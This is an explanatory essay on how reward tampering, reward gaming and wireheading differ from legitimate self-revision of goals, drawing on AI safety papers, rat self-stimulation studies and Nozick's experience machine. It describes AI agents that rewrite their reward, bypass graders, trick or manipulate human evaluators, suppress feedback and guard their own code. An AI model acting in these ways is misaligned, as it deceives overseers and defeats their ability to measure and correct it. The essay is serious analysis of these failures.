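# Distinguishing Reward Tampering from Legitimate Revision of One's Own Motivational Criteria

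## What it means for an agent to change its own standards of success

An agent, which may be a person, an animal or a computer program, has *motivational criteria*, the standards by which it selects its goals and judges whether it has met them. Some agents can change these criteria. People do so when they take up a religion or learn to like a kind of music they used to find dull, and a program can do so if it has write access to the code that scores it. Researchers in artificial intelligence worry about *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the process that measures its success. Philosophers use the term *autonomous revision* for a change of criteria that an agent makes itself in a way that counts as self-government. It can be hard to tell the two apart from a description of the change alone.

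Suppose two students enrol in a course because they want a high grade. Some weeks in, one finds that she cares whether she understands the material, and she stops checking her marks. The other gets hold of the teacher's grade book, changes his C to an A and decides that the course has gone well. Both students at first judged the term by the mark the teacher would give them. Without being forced to change, she now judges it by her understanding and he by the mark in the grade book. Hardly anyone would say that they have done the same thing, but explaining the difference takes some work.

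### Rewards, utilities and proxies

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions, observes the results and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The *reward function* is the rule, often a program, that turns information about the state of the world into that number. If $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, the agent looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected value of $R(s_1) + R(s_2) + \dots + R(s_m)$ over an episode of $m$ steps. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of chess, where the reward can stay at zero until the game ends and then be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.

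A *utility function* is an older idea from economics and decision theory. It gives each possible outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$ for how good the agent considers that outcome, and the agent picks the action $a$ that maximizes $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$. The two formulas look alike, but some physical process has to compute and deliver a reward, and an agent may be able to raise its total reward by interfering with the delivery. A utility function ranks outcomes, and it can rank "my children are safe" far above "I falsely believe that my children are safe".

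Neither function has to be written down. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that holds an explicit goal with the mammalian brain, where goals are implicit in the relative strengths of many rewards. For example, dopamine reinforces whatever actions led to food when the animal was hungry. The student who came to care about understanding has no written criteria to edit, but her criteria show in what she works for and what disappoints her.

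People who design a reward function can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they use a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy*. Everitt and Hutter borrow an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in which an agent controls an elevator. People hate waiting for elevators, so the designers first set the reward to minus the total waiting time. The best policy under this rule picks passengers up quickly and never lets them out, because time spent inside isn't counted. When the designers add transport time, the best policy serves the lower floors well but neglects the upper ones at busy hours. Squaring the times, so that one very long wait counts more than several short ones, finally gives sensible behaviour. Nobody would call these two changes to the criterion tampering, because its purpose is still to get people around the building without misery.

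*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy can diverge from its purpose. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the true reward function, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its expected total under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies with $\tilde J(\pi_2) > \tilde J(\pi_1)$ but $J(\pi_2) < J(\pi_1)$, and *unhackable* otherwise. For example, a grade is a hackable proxy for understanding if drilling on past papers earns a student 90 marks and little understanding, while reading around the subject earns 80 marks and much more understanding.

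The condition is very strict. A workshop version of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* reports that no nontrivial pair of reward functions satisfies it across all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), although any finite set of policies allows at least one such pair. So an agent that judges itself by a proxy will often have good reason to want a better one, and it will often also be able to score well on its current proxy without doing the real task.

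A criterion is also different from a goal, which is something to bring about, such as passing the exam or getting a box to the far corner of a room. An agent uses its criterion to score goals, or to score how far it has reached them. A student who drops the essay option and sits the exam because she expects a higher mark has changed her goal and kept her criterion. The student who came to care about understanding may have changed her criterion and kept her goal, since she still works on the same problem set every evening.

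The online post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* warns in a footnote that changing a reward function is not the same as changing a terminal goal, something the agent pursues for its own sake. A machine learning system trained on a reward function can end up aiming at something else, a mismatch that researchers call inner misalignment. Such a system might rewrite its reward function and keep pursuing the same goal, at least until further training on the new function changed that goal.

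### Gaming and tampering

Everitt and Hutter call it reward hacking when an agent finds a way to collect reward without doing its task. They distinguish cases where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward from cases where it modifies that process. They call the first kind *reward gaming*. Their example is an agent that Clark and Amodei described in 2016, trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. It was supposed to win the race, but without changing the scoring rule, it got more reward by going round in a small circle and collecting points from the same targets over and over, crashing into other boats as it went.

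*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found in experiments that the core behaviour in this kind of gaming persisted with larger models (up to 14 billion parameters), reworded prompts and longer histories. Papers use the terms differently. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, uses "reward hacking" only for what models learn during training, and "specification gaming" for exploiting flaws in a task once a model is in use.

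Modifying the process is reward tampering, which Everitt and Hutter classify by the part of the process that the agent changes. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the rule that determines its reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a bug in some Super Mario environments that lets a player execute arbitrary code on the computer by making the right sequence of moves in the game. A player could in principle use this bug to redefine the score.

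In *input tampering*, the rule stays the same but receives false information. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

*Feedback tampering* arises in systems that learn their reward function from a stream of human judgements. These judgements let a user correct an agent that has begun to game its reward, but they also give the agent a new way to score highly. The agent may keep the user from giving feedback while it continues to exploit an error in the reward function, or manipulate the user into approving of what it does.

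Language models have rewritten their own reward functions in experiments without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the 2024 experiments, in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and then saw this behaviour at rates below one per cent. The results update the judgement in Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's post that rewriting a reward function was beyond the reinforcement learning agents of the day in most environments. However, the training was so artificial that something like it may never come about naturally.

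The lines between the types are not sharp. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that input tampering can be seen as a special case of gaming, because a reward function that rewards faked observations lacks a check for whether they are faked. They also mention a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand so that it looked to a human observer as if it were holding the object. They classify this as input tampering, but feedback tampering seems to fit about as well, since a human supplied the judgement.

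Nobody can detect tampering with a reward function from a mathematical description of an agent and its environment alone. Everitt and Hutter point out that someone also has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and under what conditions its designers meant it to operate. A robot's designers can settle this, but it is much less clear whose intentions would settle it for a student.

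The part of Everitt and Hutter's work most relevant to the two students is their general description of tampering. An agent normally tries to influence reality so that it matches the objective. An agent that tampers "instead changes the objective to match reality", for example by altering the objective until every state counts as a goal state. This description fits the student with the grade book fairly well. Everitt and Hutter also use the source of a change to distinguish tampering, which comes from the agent, from correction, which comes from the user, and from accident.

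The student who came to care about understanding doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. No user corrected her, and it would be odd to call her change an accident. She also didn't bring her objective into line with reality, since she may well be further from success by her new standard than by her old one. Everitt and Hutter had little need for a category that fits her, because their agents are meant to learn a fixed task that somebody else has in mind.

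### Drift and hacking

Herd and colleagues sort changes of goal differently, by what changes in the agent and by whether the agent intended the change. *Motivation drift* is a change in what the agent wants through learning, as when someone learns to like mushrooms. They explain it by association. Whatever reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in itself, which is how people come to pursue money. In *representation drift*, the agent's wants stay the same but its understanding of the world changes. For example, someone who decides that cows count as pets will start to think that cows deserve the protection pets get.

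The deliberate counterparts are *motivation hacking*, in which an agent edits its own motivation system, and *representation hacking*, in which it edits its picture of the world, or arranges what it perceives, so that its goals seem to be met. An agent that values rabbits might run a simulation of rabbits instead of maintaining a habitat for live ones. In both cases, the agent's purpose is to have goals that are "easier to attain". Herd and colleagues call both "wireheading", though researchers disagree about what that term means.

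On this account, drift in an agent's motivations can do good as well as harm. Hard-wiring an artificial agent's goals, the obvious way to prevent drift, leaves those goals more exposed to changes in how the agent understands the words in them. An agent built to make people happy might start with conventional methods and, as it learned more, conclude that forcibly giving people heroin would work better. People have some protection against this because their values spread by association. For example, a Christian who loses her faith often still thinks it worthwhile to help the poor, because helping has become valuable to her in its own right, and she finds a new justification for it.

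The classification distinguishes fairly clearly between changes that happen to an agent and changes it engineers, but that distinction doesn't separate good changes from bad ones. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more. A simplified measure had replaced their richer values without anyone deliberately changing those values, and he thinks grade point averages can have the same effect. A student who arrived wanting to learn and ended up caring only about her average would have drifted for the worse.

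Deliberate change is also hard to classify. Herd and colleagues include "easier to attain" in their definition of hacking, so a person who sets out to care about something harder to attain is neither hacking nor drifting, and their scheme has no name for what she does. They do class Buddhism as representation hacking, and think it probably crosses into motivation hacking too, because it teaches people to deliberately reinterpret the meaning and value of events. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* gives meditation as an example of reward function tampering. A Buddhist could accept both descriptions as rough accounts of the mechanism and still deny that anything has gone wrong. She might say that she used to measure her life by the wrong things. Neither scheme shows whether she is right.

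### Three questions

If the mechanism and the agent's intention do not decide the matter, something else about the change has to. Three questions apply to people and programs alike:

1. Does the new criterion still answer to the world?
2. What reasons moved the agent, and would they favour the change if it did not raise the score?
3. Does the change serve, refine or defeat the agent's prior ends?

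A criterion depends on the world if events can lead, despite the agent's efforts, to an outcome that the agent would have to count as failure if it applied the criterion honestly. A criterion's name is a poor guide to whether this is true. "Understanding the material" sounds like a standard that depends on more than the student's own opinion, but a student who judges by whether she *feels* that she understands may be able to produce that feeling easily. A grade book entry is a fact about the world, but the student may be able to change it without learning anything. Evaluating a criterion therefore requires checking how its verdict depends on what happens and how much of that verdict the agent can determine on its own.

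The question about reasons is whether they would still count in favour of the change if the change had left the score the same or lowered it. A rise in the score proves little by itself, because almost any change of standard moves the score. The question is easy to answer for the elevator's designers, but harder for a person who is coming to value something new, because she may not yet have the reasons in full. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who take up a pursuit, such as learning to appreciate classical music, before they can properly appreciate its worth. Such a person knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it, and Callard argues that more familiar kinds of reason cannot take the place of this awareness. For a program, it may be unclear what having a reason means beyond the objective it used to evaluate the change.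 Philosophers of autonomy also disagree about whether an agent's present endorsement of its motives is enough or whether the history of those motives matters too.

Prior ends are whatever the agent was pursuing before the change, including ends it held only implicitly. A new criterion serves them if it tracks them better than the old one did, as the elevator's final reward function does for its designers. It defeats them if they go unmet and the agent no longer notices or minds. Refinement is less clear-cut, because the agent arrives at a more exact idea of what it was pursuing all along. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard separates self-cultivation, in which a person acquires beliefs, habits or skills that serve the values she already has, from aspiration, in which she acquires new values. Callard sees aspiration as the person's own work rather than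 something done to her, and uses a liberal arts education as her model case. If she is right, a student can change her standards by her own efforts without serving any end she had when she enrolled, and it is then uncertain whether the change serves, refines or defeats her prior ends.

Much also depends on how we describe the agent's earlier goals. We could say that the two students wanted a high grade or that they wanted what a high grade is supposed to certify, and the answer for each student depends on which description we choose.

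## The barometers and the inspector: whose goal makes it wireheading?

How we describe an agent's goals also affects whether we can accuse it of *wireheading*. For a person, the word means artificial stimulation of part of the brain in place of genuine experience. Its meaning for an AI is less settled. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong works towards a definition by imagining an AI that controls the weather. Its task is to increase air pressure, and it gets a reward for doing so. It could collect that reward in several ways:

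- It rewrites its internal reward counter.
- It alters the wire that feeds the counter.
- It threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire.
- It takes control of the world's barometers and sets them to read high.
- It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.
- It fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong thinks all of these are clearly wireheading except the carbon dioxide case. He calls that one an alignment failure, meaning the AI isn't doing what its makers wanted, but not a central example of wireheading.

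His definition starts from an implicit goal, $G$. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards $G$, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure $G$, so that the channel no longer measures it. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured. The counter, the wire, the statements of a few frightened people and the air next to each barometer are tiny compared with the atmosphere. Filling the sky with carbon dioxide is not what anyone who wanted better weather had in mind, but it changes the world on the same scale as the goal, so it is not narrow.

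The domes are an odd case because each barometer inside them still correctly measures the pressure of the air around it. Armstrong imagines the domes growing and merging until a single dome encloses the planet, at which point the AI has done its job.

Suppose the domes contain every barometer and cover a fraction $f$ of the Earth's surface, and the AI raises the pressure only inside them, by $\Delta$. The barometers all show a rise of $\Delta$, but the average pressure over the whole surface has risen by only $f\Delta$, so the readings overstate the AI's success by $(1-f)\Delta$. When the domes are small, this error is nearly the whole reported rise. It shrinks steadily to zero as the domes grow to cover the planet, and no value of $f$ marks the point where wireheading stops.

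Armstrong accepts that some cases must be ambiguous. One commenter replied that no reasonably simple utility function would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, because a small change in what an agent values can change its best plan abruptly. That may be true of an AI that cares only about barometers or only about the whole atmosphere. But an AI that cared about the pressure wherever people live would have a simple reason to put a dome over each city. Whether that is wireheading depends on whether its designers also cared about the pressure elsewhere.

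The narrowness requirement excludes some other bad behaviour. A school that teaches to the test is maximizing a proxy, but teachers would drill skills and have students memorize facts anyway, so Armstrong doesn't count this as wireheading except in extreme cases. He thinks the boat going round in circles in CoastRunners probably isn't wireheading either, because the agent is meant to hit targets and its world contains little else. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if an agent found a similar loop in a corner of SimCity, a city-building game where the score is supposed to reflect many activities. Everitt and Hutter's scheme would class both loops as gaming.

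### A broader definition and a narrower one

An earlier definition on the forum LessWrong did not require narrowness. An agent can't consult reality directly when it evaluates its plans, so instead of its true utility $U(w)$ in world $w$, it calculates a substitute $\hat U(m)$ from its model $m$ of the world. The agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a discrepancy between $U(w)$ and $\hat U(m)$, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or searches for such discrepancies.

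Armstrong complains that this definition is too general because it covers almost every instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. He agrees that all wireheading involves maximizing a proxy, but denies that maximizing a proxy is always wireheading. In the carbon dioxide example, if the AI's model doesn't specify which gases the air contains, a sky full of carbon dioxide counts as success in the model, so the broader definition makes it wireheading after all.

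The broader definition also assumes that the agent has a true utility to compare with the substitute. For an AI, we might use the designers' intentions. People have no designers, and if we used genetic fitness instead, drinking diet soda would count as wireheading because it provides sweetness without the calories.

Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, doubted that wireheading was a very useful category, however it was defined. In a comment on Armstrong's post, he described it as a fuzzy subset of specification gaming. He said he would be surprised by a solution that dealt with all wireheading but not with specification gaming, because he saw no feature that such a solution could use to tell them apart. He made an exception for kinds of wireheading that have clear features, such as reward tampering.

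Tom Everitt, commenting on the same post, had also moved away from the word "wireheading". He thought it clearer to name the component that the agent had tampered with. In his terms, Armstrong's definition was "tampering with goal measurement".

Later work suggests that a fuzzy distinction can still help people choose a remedy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the reward signal is flawed and designers must change what they reward, and cases where the environment has bugs or gaps that they must close. It calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but distinguishes it from other kinds, on the grounds that preventing it requires a system in which the agent cannot gain control of its own reward signal.

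That remedy would only partly work for the weather AI. If its designers take away its write access to the counter, it can still build domes. So Shah seems to be right that no single remedy works for everything on Armstrong's list, and Everitt's components would probably help an engineer more. But we can know which component an agent influenced without knowing whether it did anything wrong. Everitt and Hutter count only "inappropriate" influence as tampering, and whether influence is inappropriate again depends on what somebody intended.

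### The inspector

Armstrong had argued earlier in 2019, in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, that nobody can identify wireheading without referring to what someone wants. In his example, researchers invite a person to help test an AI. The tester is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on whether the tester presses it. The AI tricks the tester into pressing the button. This looks like an obvious case of wireheading, because the button was a proxy for good behaviour.

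Suppose instead that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers want the inspector to press the button and leave. The AI is then doing what the researchers want, and Armstrong calls this efficiency instead of wireheading. The AI's software and behaviour are the same in both versions.

None of this excuses the trick. The inspector still wants the button to track good behaviour, and judged by that goal, the AI has corrupted the measurement. Saying that the AI didn't wirehead means only that it served the people whose goal we chose to judge it by.

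Something similar happens when researchers train language models to write code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes several versions of a training prompt. In one, the researchers ask the model to hack the reward whenever it can, because this will help them understand their test environments. In another, they describe the same hacks as undesirable and ask the model to solve the problems normally. A model that bypasses the grading script in the same way under both prompts is following its instructions in the first case but disobeying them in the second.

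A commenter on the inspector post suggested a definition that doesn't mention what anyone wants. An agent would count as wireheading if it modified itself to access its reward function and set it to its maximum, so that nothing in the outside world could affect the reward any more. Armstrong answered that this needs the extra assumption that a maximal reward isn't what we desire, because the reward function is part of the world too. For example, someone who enters an AI in a contest for the highest score may not care how it gets the score.

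Armstrong's answer seems right, but the suggestion does identify one thing we can check without knowing anyone's wishes, which is whether a criterion still responds to events. We need a goal only to say whether anything is lost when it stops responding.

### Unauthorized and self-defeating changes

When an agent revises its own criteria, we could judge the change by the designer's goal, by the agent's previous goal, or by some ideal goal, such as the one the agent would have if it were better informed. Our judgment can depend on which goal we use.

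*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general-purpose learning agents, includes an agent that moves around a grid collecting rewards. One tile, which works much like what theorists call a delusion box, lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every observation arrives with the largest reward the program can handle, about $10^{16}$. Using the tile subverts the designer's intentions. But the agent is only trying to maximize its reward, so using the tile is almost by definition the most rational thing it can do. The designer can fairly call the change *unauthorized*, though it is not *self-defeating*, because the agent gets far more of what it was pursuing.

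A change can also be self-defeating even when it is fully authorized. Suppose the weather AI cares about the pressure of the actual atmosphere, and its designers, who have lost interest in the project, invite it to set its counter to the maximum permanently. If the counter guides what the AI does, accepting will end its work on the atmosphere. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to decline. Tomasik (2014) suggests, while calling the argument speculative, that some agents may avoid wireheading because they are smart enough to realize it would leave their goals less satisfied, judged by their current values.

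People can judge their own behavior to be self-defeating. In another comment on the inspector post, Gordon Seidoh Worley argued that addicts who take heroin feel that they are getting what they want, and that they look like wireheads only to someone who rejects their choice of values. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts can prefer at other times not to have heroin. He said he was addicted to more minor things, such as the news, and had done things that he knew before, during and after he didn't want to do.

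It can be difficult to establish what an agent's earlier goal was. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealized agent that must learn its goal from observation. People give it a large reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. If the weather AI learned its goal in this way, its whole history fits both the goal of high pressure and the goal of high reward. Rewriting the counter would defeat the first goal but serve the second.

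Even when we know the earlier goal, it is not obvious that we should judge the change by that goal alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that change their users' preferences, but much the same problem arises for an agent that changes its own. In one of their examples, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Bob's natural preference is that the AI never do this, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to do so, which means no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

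Suppose we score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so over any period longer than two steps the AI does best by converting him. If we score every step by his initial preferences instead, the AI should leave him alone, which seems better, but it should also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one. Carroll and colleagues add that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the AI's influence seem desirable. We may therefore be unable to work out which preferences to use from the formal structure alone.

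An ideal goal might help with Bob, since a better-informed Bob would probably want nothing to do with conspiracy theories. It helps less when no one is mistaken about the facts, as when someone gives up chess for music. Worley also saw a regress here, because if we judge a value by its relation to the state of the world, how much we care about that state also depends on our values.

The designer's standard makes sense for a machine that people build to do a job, but it makes less sense for the two students. The school didn't authorize the change to the grade book and could punish the student who made it, but whether he also undermined his own goal depends on what he wanted from the course. Nobody authorized the other student to start caring about understanding the material, either, but it would be strange to hold that against her.

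## Rats, the delusion box and the experience machine: losing contact with the world

We can check whether a criterion still responds to events without first deciding whose goal counts. In the experiments behind the word "wireheading", a rat sends current into its own brain and may ignore food to do it, which looks like a clear failure of this check. In two thought experiments, the delusion box and the experience machine, an agent can go further and replace some or all of what it perceives.

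### Olds and Milner's rats

James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University reported the first experiments in 1954. They found the effect by accident. In Olds's account, quoted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), an electrode missed its target in a rat's midbrain and landed in a different nerve pathway. The rat kept going back to the corner of its box where it had received a mild shock. The experimenters could soon steer it to almost any spot by giving it a small shock for every step in the right direction.

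To measure the effect, they put rats in a box with a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each press sent current to the electrode during the first three hours and did nothing during the next half-hour. Olds and Milner recorded whether the rat responded at least once in each 30-second interval. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for school psychology, lists results for 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, responded in 75–92% of the intervals when the current was on and in 6–21% when it was off. At some other sites, the current had little effect on the rats or discouraged them from pressing. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never responded while the current was on, but responded in 21–31% of the intervals after it was turned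 off.

These percentages can sound more dramatic than they are, because a rat that pressed exactly once every 30 seconds would score 100% with only 120 presses an hour. Popular summaries tend to mix up the 1954 study with later ones. For example, *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* says the 1954 rats pressed up to 2,000 times an hour for several hours until they were "completely exhausted", and a textbook caption, Macmillan's *Olds and Milner experiment*, says the electrodes were in the hypothalamus. Those descriptions fit the rats with hypothalamic electrodes in a later review, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958). One of them pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rates reached 7,000 an hour at one site further back in the brain.

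Other rats were much less driven. Olds describes one with a septal electrode that pressed about 1,000 times when it had the lever for one hour a day, but still only 1,000 times when it had the lever for 24 hours. He took this as a sign of genuine satiation. The first rat to use a lever pressed about once every five seconds, or roughly 720 times an hour. When the experimenter turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

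The stimulation could still outweigh things a rat needs. In an early test, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food ran down an arm of a maze with food at the end. It received the current halfway along, and every time it stopped there and never reached the food. Olds also made rats cross a grid that gave increasingly painful shocks to their feet. Well-fed rats tolerated far more pain to get the current than hungry rats did to get food. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats choose stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a major reward pathway, over food and water.

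None of this establishes that the rats enjoyed it. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015) credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain", and for decades most researchers thought a reward signal was a pleasure signal. Kent Berridge shared this view until the late 1980s. He explains in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that his group's studies of food reward in rats forced him to separate "wanting", the pull of a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. In this theory, "wanting" can be unconscious and need not be pleasant (*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder*).

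The difference between wanting and liking matters for the electrode experiments because a count of lever presses measures wanting. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this more directly by stimulating the hypothalamus of rats in a way that made them eat more. The rats' facial reactions to sweet tastes showed no increase in liking. A rat pressing the lever may therefore be giving up food for something it hardly enjoys. If so, wireheading is worse than people usually think, because they assume the wirehead at least feels intense pleasure.

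The rat has not deliberately revised its criteria. Experimenters installed the wire, and the rat learned what the lever did. It still has some contact with the world, because it will fail to get what it is working for if the experimenter turns off the current. But its rewards now depend on little more than a lever and a power supply, rather than on finding food, water and other rats.

### The delusion box

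*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a general version of the electrode called the *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a small program $d$ that the box applies to the observation the world sends back. If the world sends $o^e$, the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything.

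They asked which agents would use such a box. Their four agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and gives simpler ones more weight. The four agents plan the same way and differ only in what they count as success and how they weigh the future.

The *reward-seeking* agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation and tries to maximize it. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Suppose it believes with probability $p$ that it has a delusion box, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if it has one and doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

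$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns an agent half the maximum reward, it needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that already earns nearly the full reward has to be almost certain, because it has little to gain.

The *goal-seeking* agent sounds more practical. It has a goal that it can reach once, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. But the goal is defined by what the agent observes, so the box can play the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If that sequence takes three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box as soon as it thinks the chance that one exists is above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%.

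The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is hard to predict, so the agent programs the box to show something predictable, such as the same symbol over and over, and then predicts every observation correctly.

Only the *knowledge-seeking* agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it learns most from observations it did not expect. Observations it has programmed itself can't help it find out which of the many worlds containing such a box it lives in. It might try the box, but relying on it would cut off the information it seeks. Ring and Orseau offer arguments here rather than full proofs, and their argument about this agent covers an ideal version, which they expect the learning version to resemble.

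They conclude that the other three agents care only about "some inner value" and have no inherent interest in the environment. This describes the agents' behaviour correctly but can mislead about its cause, because the knowledge-seeker's score also depends only on its own history of actions and observations. The knowledge-seeker stays in contact with the world because it can't earn that score with observations it has made up. An agent could pass this test and still be dangerous, for instance if destroying a city gave it the most information.

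The reward-seeker only needs to overwrite its reward, so it can leave the rest of its observations intact and still know what is going on outside the delusion box. Ring and Orseau compare the box with drug use, but note that this agent, unlike a human drug user, keeps its ability to reason and take in information. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their observations of the world, which makes them effectively blind. So an agent can lose contact with the world in its beliefs, or only in what it counts as success.

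In a second set of arguments, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so even a reward-seeker has to guard against damage. Once the box guarantees full reward, the agent can fail only by ceasing to be the agent that programs the box. In a simplified case, they show that the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. A goal-seeker might first look for somewhere safe to use its box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. Neither agent is as passive as the rat at its lever. By the loose definition given at the start, a criterion depends on the world if events can bring about failure. The code-preserving agent's criterion meets that definition because someone could always delete its code, but it depends only on whether the code survives, which has nothing to do with the task.

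### Caring about the state of the world

One way to keep an agent away from the box is to define success in terms of the world instead of the agent's observations. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2012 under the name *model-based utility functions*. The agent uses its observations to build a model of its environment, and its utility function scores the environment as modeled. If such an agent programs a delusion box to show a tidy house, it will not believe that the house is tidy, because its model also contains the box and the program it wrote.

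Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reward maximizers from utility maximizers by how they rank actions. A reward maximizer ranks actions by the reward it expects to observe, while a utility maximizer ranks them by the expected utility of the resulting state, regardless of the observed reward. Suppose a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and would win 60% of its games and lose the rest. Playing honestly is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to both agents. If the program can make its sensor always report a win, but loses the real game by doing so, tampering is worth 1 to the reward maximizer and −1 to the utility maximizer.

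This solution requires somebody to write down the utility function, which is easy enough for chess but very hard for a task such as making people happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal picture of the world, which the designers may not be able to read if the agent is a neural network.

Everitt and Hutter try to avoid the difficulty by having the agent treat rewards as evidence about what its designers value. Before it acts, the agent compares the reward it expects to see with the reward it thinks the resulting state would deserve, and it may only take actions for which the two sets of probabilities agree. Normal play passes this test, but rigging the sensor to show a 1 fails, because the agent is sure it will see a 1 but not that the board will deserve it. They compare this with looking for milk in the fridge, where seeing milk should change your belief about whether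 the fridge contains any, but deciding to open the door should not. Tampering is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

Their rule allows an agent to learn what is valuable, but forbids actions that the agent can predict will push its opinion in a particular direction. A similar rule for people need not forbid the kind of learning that Callard describes, even though someone who takes a music course in order to love music expects to rate music more highly afterwards. Callard's student already believes that music is worth more than she can yet hear in it. If she is right, the course moves her judgement towards what she already expected the evidence to support, without giving her false evidence.

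A utility function defined over a model also depends on the model's accuracy. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) concedes that his agent needs an accurate model, but thinks that an agent with an inaccurate one will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

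### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar choice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you would think and feel you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. You could choose your experiences in advance, and once inside you would not know you were in the tank. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life. He thought you should not, because we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, as well as have the experience of doing and being them.

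Everitt and Hutter remark in a footnote that a reward maximizer would enter the experience machine, while an agent that maximizes utility over states of the world would not. The claim about the reward maximizer follows if the machine can supply the reward. The claim about the utility maximizer needs a qualification, because the agent's own brain is part of the world. An agent whose utility depends only on how pleasant its experiences are is still maximizing utility over states of the world, and it would enter the machine. The claim holds for agents that care about things outside their own experience, such as novels and friends.

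Most people side with Nozick when they hear his version. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84% of the students he asked would not connect. But they may be refusing because they dislike giving up the life they have, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked people to imagine being told that they had been in a machine all along, and that they could either return to reality or stay connected and forget being told. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. Only half chose to leave even when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

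The Monaco result is more telling because, if contact with reality mattered above all else, nearly everyone should have left for a life that was both real and luxurious. Only half did, though those who stayed may have been reluctant to abandon people they loved, even simulated ones. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had spent about half of his life in a machine, and the answers split fairly evenly. People seem to care about contact with the world, but much less uniformly than the original thought experiment implies.

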